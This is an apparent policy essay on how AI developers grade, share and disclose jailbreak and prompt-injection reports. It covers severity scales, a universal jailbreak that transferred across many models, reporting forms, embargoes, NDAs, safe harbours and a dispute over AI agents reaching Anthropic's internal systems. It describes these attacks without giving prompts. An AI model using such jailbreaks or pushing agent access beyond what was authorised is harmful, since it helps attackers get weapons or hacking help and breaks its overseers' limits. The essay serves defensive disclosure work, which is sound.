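Before members rely on a scale, they could have graders at several companies independently score the same 50 old reports. If the graders often differed by two or more levels, rewards based on those levels would depend mainly on who did the grading. If they disagreed mostly about capability gain, that would be a reason to fund better comparison tests before refining the other axes.

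### Developers as their own judges

A developer benefits from giving its own failures a low rating, which saves money, justifies a slower repair and looks better to governments and customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports against rubrics that the finders can't see, and want developers to share those rubrics. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies being graded will have a credibility problem, and that a body such as OWASP should maintain it.

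OWASP is already developing its own system, AIVSS, which covers other AI vulnerabilities as well as jailbreaks. A founding member of that project wrote the Resilient Cyber post, so the post isn't a neutral source on who should run the scale. AIVSS isn't entirely separate from the developers either, since its founding members include people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. They also include people from government agencies, a bank and a university, who have less reason to want low ratings.

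Developers can reasonably reply that they are able to compare a jailbroken model with an unguarded version of the same model, which outsiders usually can't do. Finders also have an incentive to exaggerate, because a higher rating brings them more money and attention. If Anthropic's account is right, the most damaging misjudgment so far came from outsiders who rated a jailbreak as more serious than it was.

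Under Anthropic's rule, a developer can use discretion to raise a jailbreak's rating but not to lower it. This limits self-serving judgments only after the developer has scored the four axes. A developer that wants a low rating can still get one during scoring by giving zero for capability gain. In cybersecurity, outsiders can check that score more easily than they can check most of what happens inside a developer. They can test whether other public models find the same vulnerability, much as Anthropic did after Amazon's report.

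That check requires access to the evidence. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), MLCommons withholds the attack prompts from the public but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence. A shared programme could have the affected developer grade first and explain each score, then send disputed cases to graders with similar access who work for none of the members. This would cost much less than having outsiders grade everything. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would go further and do the grading itself.

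### What a single score leaves out

Software companies have used CVSS for about two decades. Resilient Cyber warns that CVSS scores describe how bad a vulnerability could be in theory, but many organisations used them to decide what to fix first. Organisations have needed other tools for that decision, such as EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced repair deadlines driven by CVSS with a decision process called SSVC.

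Jailbreak scores could be misused as measures of each customer's risk. As Resilient Cyber points out, one technique might work both on a customer service chatbot and on an agent with access to a company's live systems, but with very different consequences. The developer usually doesn't know what every customer has connected to its model. A shared programme can reasonably use one severity rating for rewards, but customers need to know which abilities the jailbreak unlocks to judge their own exposure.

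### Extending the method to biology

Anthropic's draft covers only hacking, while the largest regular rewards for jailbreaks are for biological threats. Discoverability and ease of weaponization should carry over to biology with few changes. Breadth needs a different meaning, because whether a jailbreak helps with every step towards one biological weapon may matter more than how many different weapons it covers.

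The main difficulty is measuring capability gain. A grader can test an attack program on an isolated computer in minutes, but nobody should make a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work. The usual alternative is an uplift study, a controlled trial that compares people with and without access to a model, but a programme can't run a new one for every report.

Such trials also need a standard for what counts as a meaningful difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer's policy that set thresholds for both weapons and hacking at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools. The policy never said how much uplift was material, and the evaluation gave it 25% for quantifying its thresholds. Graders using a severity scale for biology would have to decide how much uplift is material for every report.

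The Log4Shell example also works less well in biology. Publishing a software vulnerability helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can then patch it and scan for it. Publishing a dangerous biological method helps defenders much less. A jailbreak that repeats a published method adds little to what a determined expert can find, but it might still help a beginner who couldn't have found or understood the original. CJS gives its highest capability-gain scores to jailbreaks that help experts. A biology scale should probably give more weight to jailbreaks that help beginners, since beginners are the people Anthropic's biology bounty is mainly meant to stop.

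Anthropic's 2024 checklists and FAR.AI's cost estimates measure how completely the safeguards failed. Neither requires anyone to test a weapon, so both could support rewards now. But a government couldn't use either to learn how much more dangerous the attacker has become. To estimate that, the developer could run uplift studies on each model without its safeguards before release, and treat the result as the most that any jailbreak of that model could add to an attacker's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists separate briefs on biosafety thresholds and on evaluations of biological risk, so its members would have some common material to start from.

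## Getting one report to every affected developer

Jailbreaks and prompt injections often work on more than one company's models. In Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, prompt injections that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, found a universal jailbreak while working on something else. Barton-Cooper needed about three days to confirm that it worked, without any adjustment, on three of the four leading models of the time.

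Barton-Cooper later ran the same jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Of the 21 models tested with reasoning switched off, 17 gave at least one answer that an automatic grader scored as completely harmful, as did 15 of the 21 tested with reasoning on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every DeepSeek model complied with nearly all the requests, but three newer Claude models complied with none.

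This was one run of one jailbreak, so it can't establish how often jailbreaks transfer in general. It still illustrates why a list of affected developers is hard to draw up and quickly goes out of date. Two models from the same company can react in opposite ways, and each new release may add or remove a company.

### One finder, many inboxes

Someone who finds a jailbreak like this must first work out where to send it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that even experienced researchers often don't know, partly because developers keep separate inboxes for different kinds of report. Barton-Cooper sent the jailbreak to xAI's address for such problems and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have needed personal contacts at developers to get findings to the right team, and most researchers have no such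 contacts.

Filling in the forms also takes time. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 fields (OpenAI's security bounty) and 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems kept by the research non-profit MITRE). Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. This is a bigger deterrent to an unpaid finder who expects a dozen automated replies than to someone who has already spent three days confirming a jailbreak.

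Even long forms can leave out what developers need. Most ask only for the model's name, though developers also want to know the version and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or plans to, which affects how much time developers have to fix it.

Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine provide for public disclosure, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. Only four of those eight, CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE ATLAS and 0DIN, let an outsider file one report about any company's model and reasonably hope that other organisations will hear of it. Three of the other four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. The last, from the OECD,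 an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was not yet open to the public.

The finder also has to decide how long to keep the vulnerability private. Barton-Cooper began notifying developers in September 2025. He eventually published the test results with only a very general description of the method, and offered developers and government AI institutes a fuller report privately. By then, another jailbreaker had independently developed a similar prompt and posted it online, so withholding the method had not kept the approach secret.

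Grok models had also become much more resistant to the jailbreak by then. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report, or its general improvements may have happened to block it, but nobody has confirmed either. Without an answer from the company, a finder can't tell whether to send another warning and has little reason to think reporting the next jailbreak would be worth the trouble.

### A common form

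In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and co-authors, proposed a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, describe its main elements as standard flaw reports, clear rules and a safe harbour for finders, and a central hub to collect and analyse flaws. Both work for HackerOne, which sells disclosure services and contributed to Longpre's paper. Majumdar and colleagues explain that coordination centres would send each report to the organisations subscribed to its tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

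With subscriptions, finders would no longer need to know whom to tell, but the system would depend on accurate tags. If a finder tries a jailbreak only on Llama, the report will carry only Llama's tag, and OpenAI won't see it even if the jailbreak also works on ChatGPT. Developers could avoid this by subscribing to every jailbreak report. But each subscriber would then receive working attacks on its competitors' models, so the hub would have to choose its subscribers carefully.

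FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released on 1 July 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but nobody from SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer. Finders wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted plenty of detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only the questions relevant to each case.

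The form has eight steps. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form rejects the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

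The finder then names the affected systems and can add contact details. Later questions cover the kinds of harm, how to reproduce the flaw, the supporting evidence and any plans to publish. Finally, FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It also suggests recipients based on the models named and the type of flaw. The finder can send the report to some or all of them, or just download it.

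FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so attackers have no central collection to steal. The suggested recipients can include both developers that need a working example and incident databases that make their contents public. The design allows developers to receive the full technical details while the databases receive only what is safe to publish.

But FLARE-AI's routing has the same weakness as the subscription tags, because it relies on the finder to name the affected models. FLARE-AI also can't make developers respond. It delivers reports partly through their official email addresses, so a report about Grok might go to the same address that sent Barton-Cooper an automated reply.

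### From the form to CERT/CC

The connection to CERT/CC could help with both problems. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can pass reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for coordinating disclosure. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign CVE numbers, publish a note, and check whether other companies' products share the flaw. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the university's AI security response team and advised FLARE-AI, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one system usually isn't checking for it in others.

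CERT/CC can also publish a report without a developer's consent, which gives companies a reason to respond. That is not always enough. When CERT/CC reported two jailbreaks to developers, the only reply it could publish was DeepSeek's.

There is little evidence yet that the new route works. At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and Zhu and colleagues called it a demo. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use prototypes to report flaws the researchers had already found. These sessions helped improve the form, but they couldn't show whether developers would fix flaws sooner. The project appears to have published no usage figures since launch. The most useful figure would be the number of reports that led a second developer to make a change.

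### What Frontier Model Forum members share

Developers can also warn one another directly. Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, listed its six members in June testimony as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes three kinds of information that members may share:

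- flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as information about who is trying to break into or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as a model's ability to help develop weapons.

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and concerns major risks to public safety and national security, so it probably wouldn't cover most data leaks in a single company's product. The agreement also deals with trade secrets and competition law, which are obstacles for competitors exchanging technical information but wouldn't be for a finder. The Forum has built legal and technical arrangements for both.

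The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped make their models safer. So in principle, a finder who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI may indirectly warn five other companies.

The finder can't tell whether that happened. The update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks shared, name the members that shared them or report how quickly anyone fixed them. Since sharing is voluntary, a member could receive everything the others share without contributing anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. This seems reasonable, because totals and repair times needn't reveal any attack.

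The agreement also leaves out many developers, including SpaceXAI, Mistral and all the Chinese companies. In its February update, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI.

Wider membership would help but probably wouldn't be enough. Google had been party to the agreement for more than a year when its Gemini 3.1 Pro did second worst in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, ahead of only SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

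### Databases, identifiers and alerts

Several other organisations collect reports about AI flaws, but collecting a report does not by itself get it to the companies that can fix the problem. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes an initiative MITRE launched in October 2024 that gives businesses a secure way to share information about attacks on their AI systems. Such records help defenders learn how real attacks happen, but they are less useful to someone who has found a jailbreak that nobody has yet used in an attack.

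AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, accepts reports about any company's systems and can make them public. But in their survey, Longpre and colleagues did not credit it with a process for coordinating with affected developers. A finder who sends AVID a jailbreak without first telling the developers risks informing attackers before anyone has a fix.

CVE numbers could also help by giving several companies one name for the same problem. They work well for software like SGLang, whose users can check which version they run, but a company can change a hosted model without users noticing. After the company fixes a flaw, outsiders may be unable to reproduce it. Longpre and colleagues mention only two CVE records related to machine learning, but they must be counting narrowly, since CERT/CC routinely assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in the software that runs models. A record for a jailbreak that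 works on six hosted models would need to describe the technique and list the affected models separately.

The US government has its own coordination programme, Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises about it overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Deciding what to patch first is mainly a problem for users of ordinary software, and it is unclear whether Gold Eagle will handle jailbreaks.

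The newest international commitment is the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The first signatories were the leaders of six countries (including France and Canada), ten companies and four non-governmental organisations (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026).

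Of the Forum's six members, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Call. The seven other companies that signed include Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, so the Call could extend warnings to developers outside the Forum. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers belong to neither group.

An alert about a serious incident may also come too late to prevent the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes incident reporting, in which companies typically notify authorities after something has happened, from sharing information about flaws and threats. The best time to tell other developers about a universal jailbreak is before anyone has used it, when it is a flaw but not yet an incident. The Call won't require signatories to share it at that stage unless they define serious incidents broadly.

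### An independent clearinghouse

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would do what these bodies do separately or not at all. It would accept reports all year, check finders' identities, grade jailbreaks, warn all affected developers at once, notify the relevant government bodies and pay finders from a common fund. After the embargo, it would help finders publish their work. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

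The clearinghouse would first have to find out which developers were affected. It could test the technique on all the main models, as Barton-Cooper did, preferably with the developers' permission. Gray Swan's results suggest starting with the best-protected models, because prompt injections that beat the strongest model often beat the others too, but not the reverse. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a report of a technique that beats a strong model should go to nearly every developer, while a report of one that beats only weak models could go to far fewer.

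Telling governments at the same time as developers is more controversial. Developers may hesitate to fund an organisation whose warnings could lead to more export controls like those on Claude Fable 5. But an independent grade might have calmed that dispute by giving officials an assessment that didn't come from Anthropic. The clearinghouse could grade a jailbreak first and notify governments immediately only if its severity exceeds an agreed level.

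Like any common fund, the clearinghouse would also face free-riding. Refusing to warn companies that don't pay would leave their users exposed, so it would be better to reserve other benefits for members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a secure collection of shared data for training classifiers, and access to it could be limited to companies that contribute.

### How long to wait, and for whom

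An embargo has to give developers time to act without letting them delay forever. The usual 45 or 90 days can be enough for a developer with good defences. Anthropic, for example, quickly fixed Amazon's jailbreak. But the book-extraction procedure still worked on some systems after 90 days.

If disclosure waited until every developer had a fix, the slowest one would determine the date. Suppose each affected developer has an 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all of them finish in time is about 33% (0.8⁵) for five developers and about 11% for ten. A clearinghouse that handles widely transferable jailbreaks must therefore expect at least one developer to still be exposed at most of its deadlines.

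CERT/CC publishes at its deadline even if there is no patch, and people who run a program like SGLang can then take precautions. Users of a hosted chatbot do not have that option. If a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, the likely victims may not use the product at all, and publishing the full method would not help them protect themselves.

The clearinghouse could instead publish in two stages. At the deadline, it would announce that the jailbreak exists and name the developers that had fixed it and those that had not responded. It would release technical details later, or only to researchers it had vetted. Naming the slow developers would pressure them but also tell attackers where to look, so the announcement should reveal as little as possible about the method. Outsiders would have to trust the clearinghouse's tests, which is one reason for its independence.

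Developers can release their fixes at different times. In open-source software, a patch can show attackers exactly where the vulnerability was, so companies that share the code have good reason to coordinate their releases. A new filter on a hosted model reveals much less, because outsiders can't read it. The embargo would therefore restrict only publication, and a fast developer could deploy its fix in the first week while others were still working.

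Deciding who should hear first is also simpler for ordinary software. OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling software flaws found with AI lets a project's maintainers decide who learns first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). A jailbreak that works on six competing models has no equivalent maintainer. If the finder or the first developer notified chose the order, some companies would get a head start on their competitors, so notifying all of them at once seems fairer.

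Many flaws don't need an embargo. In its disclosure policy, Transluce promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. It puts most problems with model behavior in a separate category because it also wants to stay free to publish research. A clearinghouse could use a similar division, since keeping every rude or inaccurate answer secret for 90 days would take a lot of staff time and protect almost nobody.

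### Leaks and rediscovery

Each additional recipient is another place from which a jailbreak could leak. Suppose every organisation that knows about it has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿᵐ, where n is the number of organisations and m the number of months:

| Organisations told | Chance of a leak in one month | Chance of a leak in three months |
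|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 17% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 120 | 70% | 97% |

The 1% rate is invented, but the comparison shows why a warning list can't simply keep growing. The Frontier Model Forum has six member organisations. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A group that large could usefully share general advice about defences, but it would struggle to keep a working jailbreak secret.

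The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by sending most recipients only a summary and letting developers test their models through its own system without receiving a copy of the prompt. But it would then hold a large collection of unfixed jailbreaks, and Longpre and colleagues warn that such collections attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports. A clearinghouse that grades and tests jailbreaks has to keep them at least for a while, so it would need strong security and a rule for deleting them when they are no longer needed.

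Outsiders may find the same jailbreak during an embargo even if nobody leaks it. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they have a 27% chance over three months. Every technique in Barton-Cooper's jailbreak was already public, and somebody else soon built a similar one, so 10% may be too low for jailbreaks like this. Fixing the flaw faster reduces the risk, but telling fewer companies doesn't. For combinations of known techniques, the clearinghouse should probably keep the embargo short and warn every developer that can act quickly. It could allow more time for a method that took specialists months to discover.

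### Models that nobody can recall

An embargo keeps a vulnerability secret temporarily so that developers can repair it. This doesn't suit open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Newer open models such as Kimi K3 resisted Barton-Cooper's jailbreak better than older ones, but the old copies remain in use, so the clearinghouse would never publish if it waited until every copy was safe.

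Keeping a jailbreak secret also offers less protection when the model's weights are public. Someone with the weights can run the model without the developer's external filters, or retrain it to stop refusing, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. A new jailbreak therefore helps a capable attacker less with an open model than with a closed one, though it may still help a beginner.

The companies that run open models for customers may be the most useful ones to warn. Although they didn't train the model, they can add filters or replace an old version, as a closed developer would. There could be dozens of these companies, and sharing the report with all of them would greatly increase the risk of a leak, so it would make sense to send them a summary or a ready-made filter before the full prompt.

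The deadline should depend on which affected systems can still be fixed. If a jailbreak works only on an old open model, a long embargo achieves little, and publication would at least alert businesses using that model to add protection or switch. If the jailbreak also works on closed models, the clearinghouse should keep the method confidential while their developers work on a fix, because publishing it as a flaw in the open model would expose the closed models too.

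## Confidentiality terms and legal risk

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) may prevent a finder from warning other affected developers about a jailbreak. The largest regular rewards for jailbreaks come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties, and both require participants to sign an NDA.

### What a participant signs

Under Anthropic's published rules, participants may reveal without permission only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, the names of other participants or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". The rules give no end date for these restrictions, so a participant could need permission to discuss a jailbreak years after Anthropic had fixed it. Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely.

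For its April 2026 contest, OpenAI stated, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." When it made the programme permanent in July, OpenAI said accepted applicants would sign an NDA but did not describe its terms.

Suppose a participant finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT, and reports it to Anthropic. Read literally, Anthropic's rules forbid telling OpenAI or the UK AI Security Institute, because that would disclose the jailbreak outside the programme. The participant also loses a chance at OpenAI's $50,000 prize. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reasonably describe warning other developers as legally ambiguous. Many NDAs exempt information that the signer already knew, and a court might refuse to enforce one that hid a serious danger, but few people would risk a lawsuit to test this.

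The closed bounty also conflicts with Anthropic's policy for ordinary vulnerabilities, under which finders should report a shared vulnerability to every affected company.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage those dangers, so it doesn't cover outside bounty hunters.

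Anthropic's terms allow the company to share a jailbreak, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, but the person who reported it can't count on the company doing so.

### How much secrecy is enough

The case for secrecy is strong until the developer has a fix, because anyone can use a published jailbreak immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge this risk, but object to confidentiality terms that continue after the fix and keep governments and other developers uninformed. They argue that such terms do more for a company's reputation than for public safety.

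Lasting secrecy also deters people. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the forum Hacker News whose interests suited OpenAI's contest but who thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". One comment can't show how many people stay away, but if many skilled people do, a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence that none exists, and some of those people will post what they find on social media instead.

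Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers about it.

| Terms | Publication after a fix | Telling another affected developer | Telling a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | With Anthropic's consent | With Anthropic's consent | With Anthropic's consent |
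| OpenAI's biology contest, April 2026 | No stated exception to the NDA | No stated exception | No stated exception |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks | Allowed once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing | Allowed | – |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal | Allowed in general terms | Allowed | Allowed |

The dash means that Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't mention governments in their account of that channel.

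The proposal should also require test questions and classifier details to stay secret for as long as the developer uses them, since a leak would help attackers and spoil the test. The NDA should specify which developer's fix "after a fix" means, because the first developer may fix a transferable jailbreak months before the others.

Even people who want more open bounties see some use for NDAs. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment with no sensitive information, but still having them sign an NDA.

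Anthropic already accepts looser terms for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The programme it opened after the model's suspension doesn't require finders to sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats hacking more openly than biology. That may be right, but publication also helps defenders less in biology than in hacking. This justifies more secrecy towards the public about biology jailbreaks, but not withholding them from OpenAI.

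### Testing without an invitation

Researchers outside a bounty haven't signed an NDA, but they have accepted the product's terms of use, which usually prohibit trying to get harmful answers. Cohen and Sherrets add that many providers prohibit "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which could be read broadly enough to cover ordinary testing.

The most likely penalty for researchers is a closed account, which can end their work without a court case. Around the start of 2024, for example, Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist who was showing that its image generator could reproduce stills from well-known films.

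Most jailbreakers face less risk under criminal law than the terms of use suggest. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. Jailbreaking a chatbot through one's own account is therefore unlikely to be a crime under the Act. The risk is much higher for someone who reads other customers' prompts to prove that a permission check is missing, even though bounties accept this kind of flaw most readily. Companies can also sue under the Act, and other countries have their own rules.

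Another concern is Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Good-faith security research has an exemption, and supporters including HackerOne asked for a similar one for AI research. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans rather than from Section 1201. That reasoning suggests much AI testing is lawful under copyright law, but it gives researchers less certainty than an exemption would have.

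### Safe harbours since 2024

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect their accounts from suspension.

The technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep, because a researcher's questions about nerve gas look the same as a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested having independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Vetting works well for established academics but less well for the unknown newcomers who are often useful in bounties. Anyone could appeal, but only after losing access to their account.

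Developers have since adopted the legal promise more widely, but unevenly. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Many vendors had no policy, so this works out at about 54 of the 264, or one in five.

Some safe harbour promises are weaker than they sound. Many policies tell researchers to obey "all applicable laws and regulations" without naming any. If the safe harbour depends on that condition, it protects only researchers who haven't broken the law, and they need it least. A safe harbour may also cover only flaws within a programme's scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a policy that excludes jailbreaks may not protect jailbreakers.

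In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of use that would prohibit it. The safe harbour covers only systems controlled by companies that have adopted it.

Governments offer researchers partial legal protection. Since May 2022, US Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy concerns security flaws, so it fits a test for prompt injection better than a test for racial bias. HackerOne has urged the department to cover AI research as well. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Belgium went further in 2023 and passed a law protecting people who look for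 vulnerabilities without permission, provided that they report promptly, do no more than necessary and don't publish without the national cybersecurity centre's consent.

The most specific promise to AI researchers is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not, for example, disrupt the service or misuse customers' data. A developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase a large-scale risk.

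Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. It is unclear whether participants in a closed bounty count as independent evaluators under the code. If they do, a permanent ban on discussing a repaired jailbreak would be hard to reconcile with the 30-day limit.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

A safe harbour protects researchers who follow the rules, so it matters who decides whether they did. This became a public dispute in October 2026. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that the startup's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through vulnerabilities in other firms' business software. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal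 messages.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral said it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

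The accounts of what was exposed may be compatible, since it's possible to find a path to salary records without reading them. The argument about the rules depends on what Cathedral told Anthropic and when, which outsiders can't judge from the companies' statements. Both companies had reasons to present the test in a certain way. Cathedral sells security technology, and one of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic had just suffered an embarrassing intrusion.

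Anthropic's demand for a full account is reasonable in principle. A company can't repair everything, or tell everyone whose data was exposed, unless it knows what the researchers accessed. Under the EU's data protection law, it may have only 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a breach. A bounty hunter should therefore stop once the vulnerability is proven and list everything they opened.

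The rules of Anthropic's public bounty give the company "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, even when Anthropic is the one accusing the researcher. A shared programme could send disputes about good faith to someone who works for neither side.

The case also shows a limit of any one company's safe harbour. Anthropic can authorise tests of its own systems, but it usually can't authorise an attack on a supplier's software. A researcher who tests both may need permission from both companies.

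### When a record becomes evidence

Developers also have legal worries, including the risk, described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, that a record of a reported jailbreak will later help someone sue them. This risk is real because the plaintiff in a typical US negligence case has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and a dated report is good evidence that the developer could foresee it.

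Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak in March, a criminal uses it to hurt people in June, and the developer fixes it in July. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence prevents the victims from using the July fix to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise delay repairs that looked like admissions of fault. The rule doesn't exclude the March report. But if the developer had fixed the jailbreak in April, the same report would have helped its defence by showing that it responded quickly. The victims would also have to prove that the jailbreak contributed to the harm.

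Ignoring an outside report gives the developer little protection, because the finder keeps a copy. The automated reply that xAI sent Barton-Cooper would help to show that the company had received the warning. Developers probably have a stronger incentive to avoid records in their internal work. If nobody outside the company knows about a flaw, the developer can choose not to investigate it or write it down, or can have lawyers run the investigation, which may keep the findings out of court.

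Some developers care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI retreated after public criticism.

Liability can also reach a developer's customers and strangers. One of Anthropic's test incidents affected 15 outside systems that the model had not detected, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The law firm says the legal consequences include questions about the timing of notices and what a company knew.

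### Can competitors share what they find?

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so developers' lawyers may hesitate to approve sending a competitor a list of jailbreaks. In the United States, the risk from purely technical sharing seems low. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans.

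The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 includes an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats to the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems and their data. A prompt injection that steals files fits this description. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon may not, because it doesn't compromise a system or its data, which is also why CVSS scores it zero. The law also has an expiry date and lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025. A shared programme for jailbreaks would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption.

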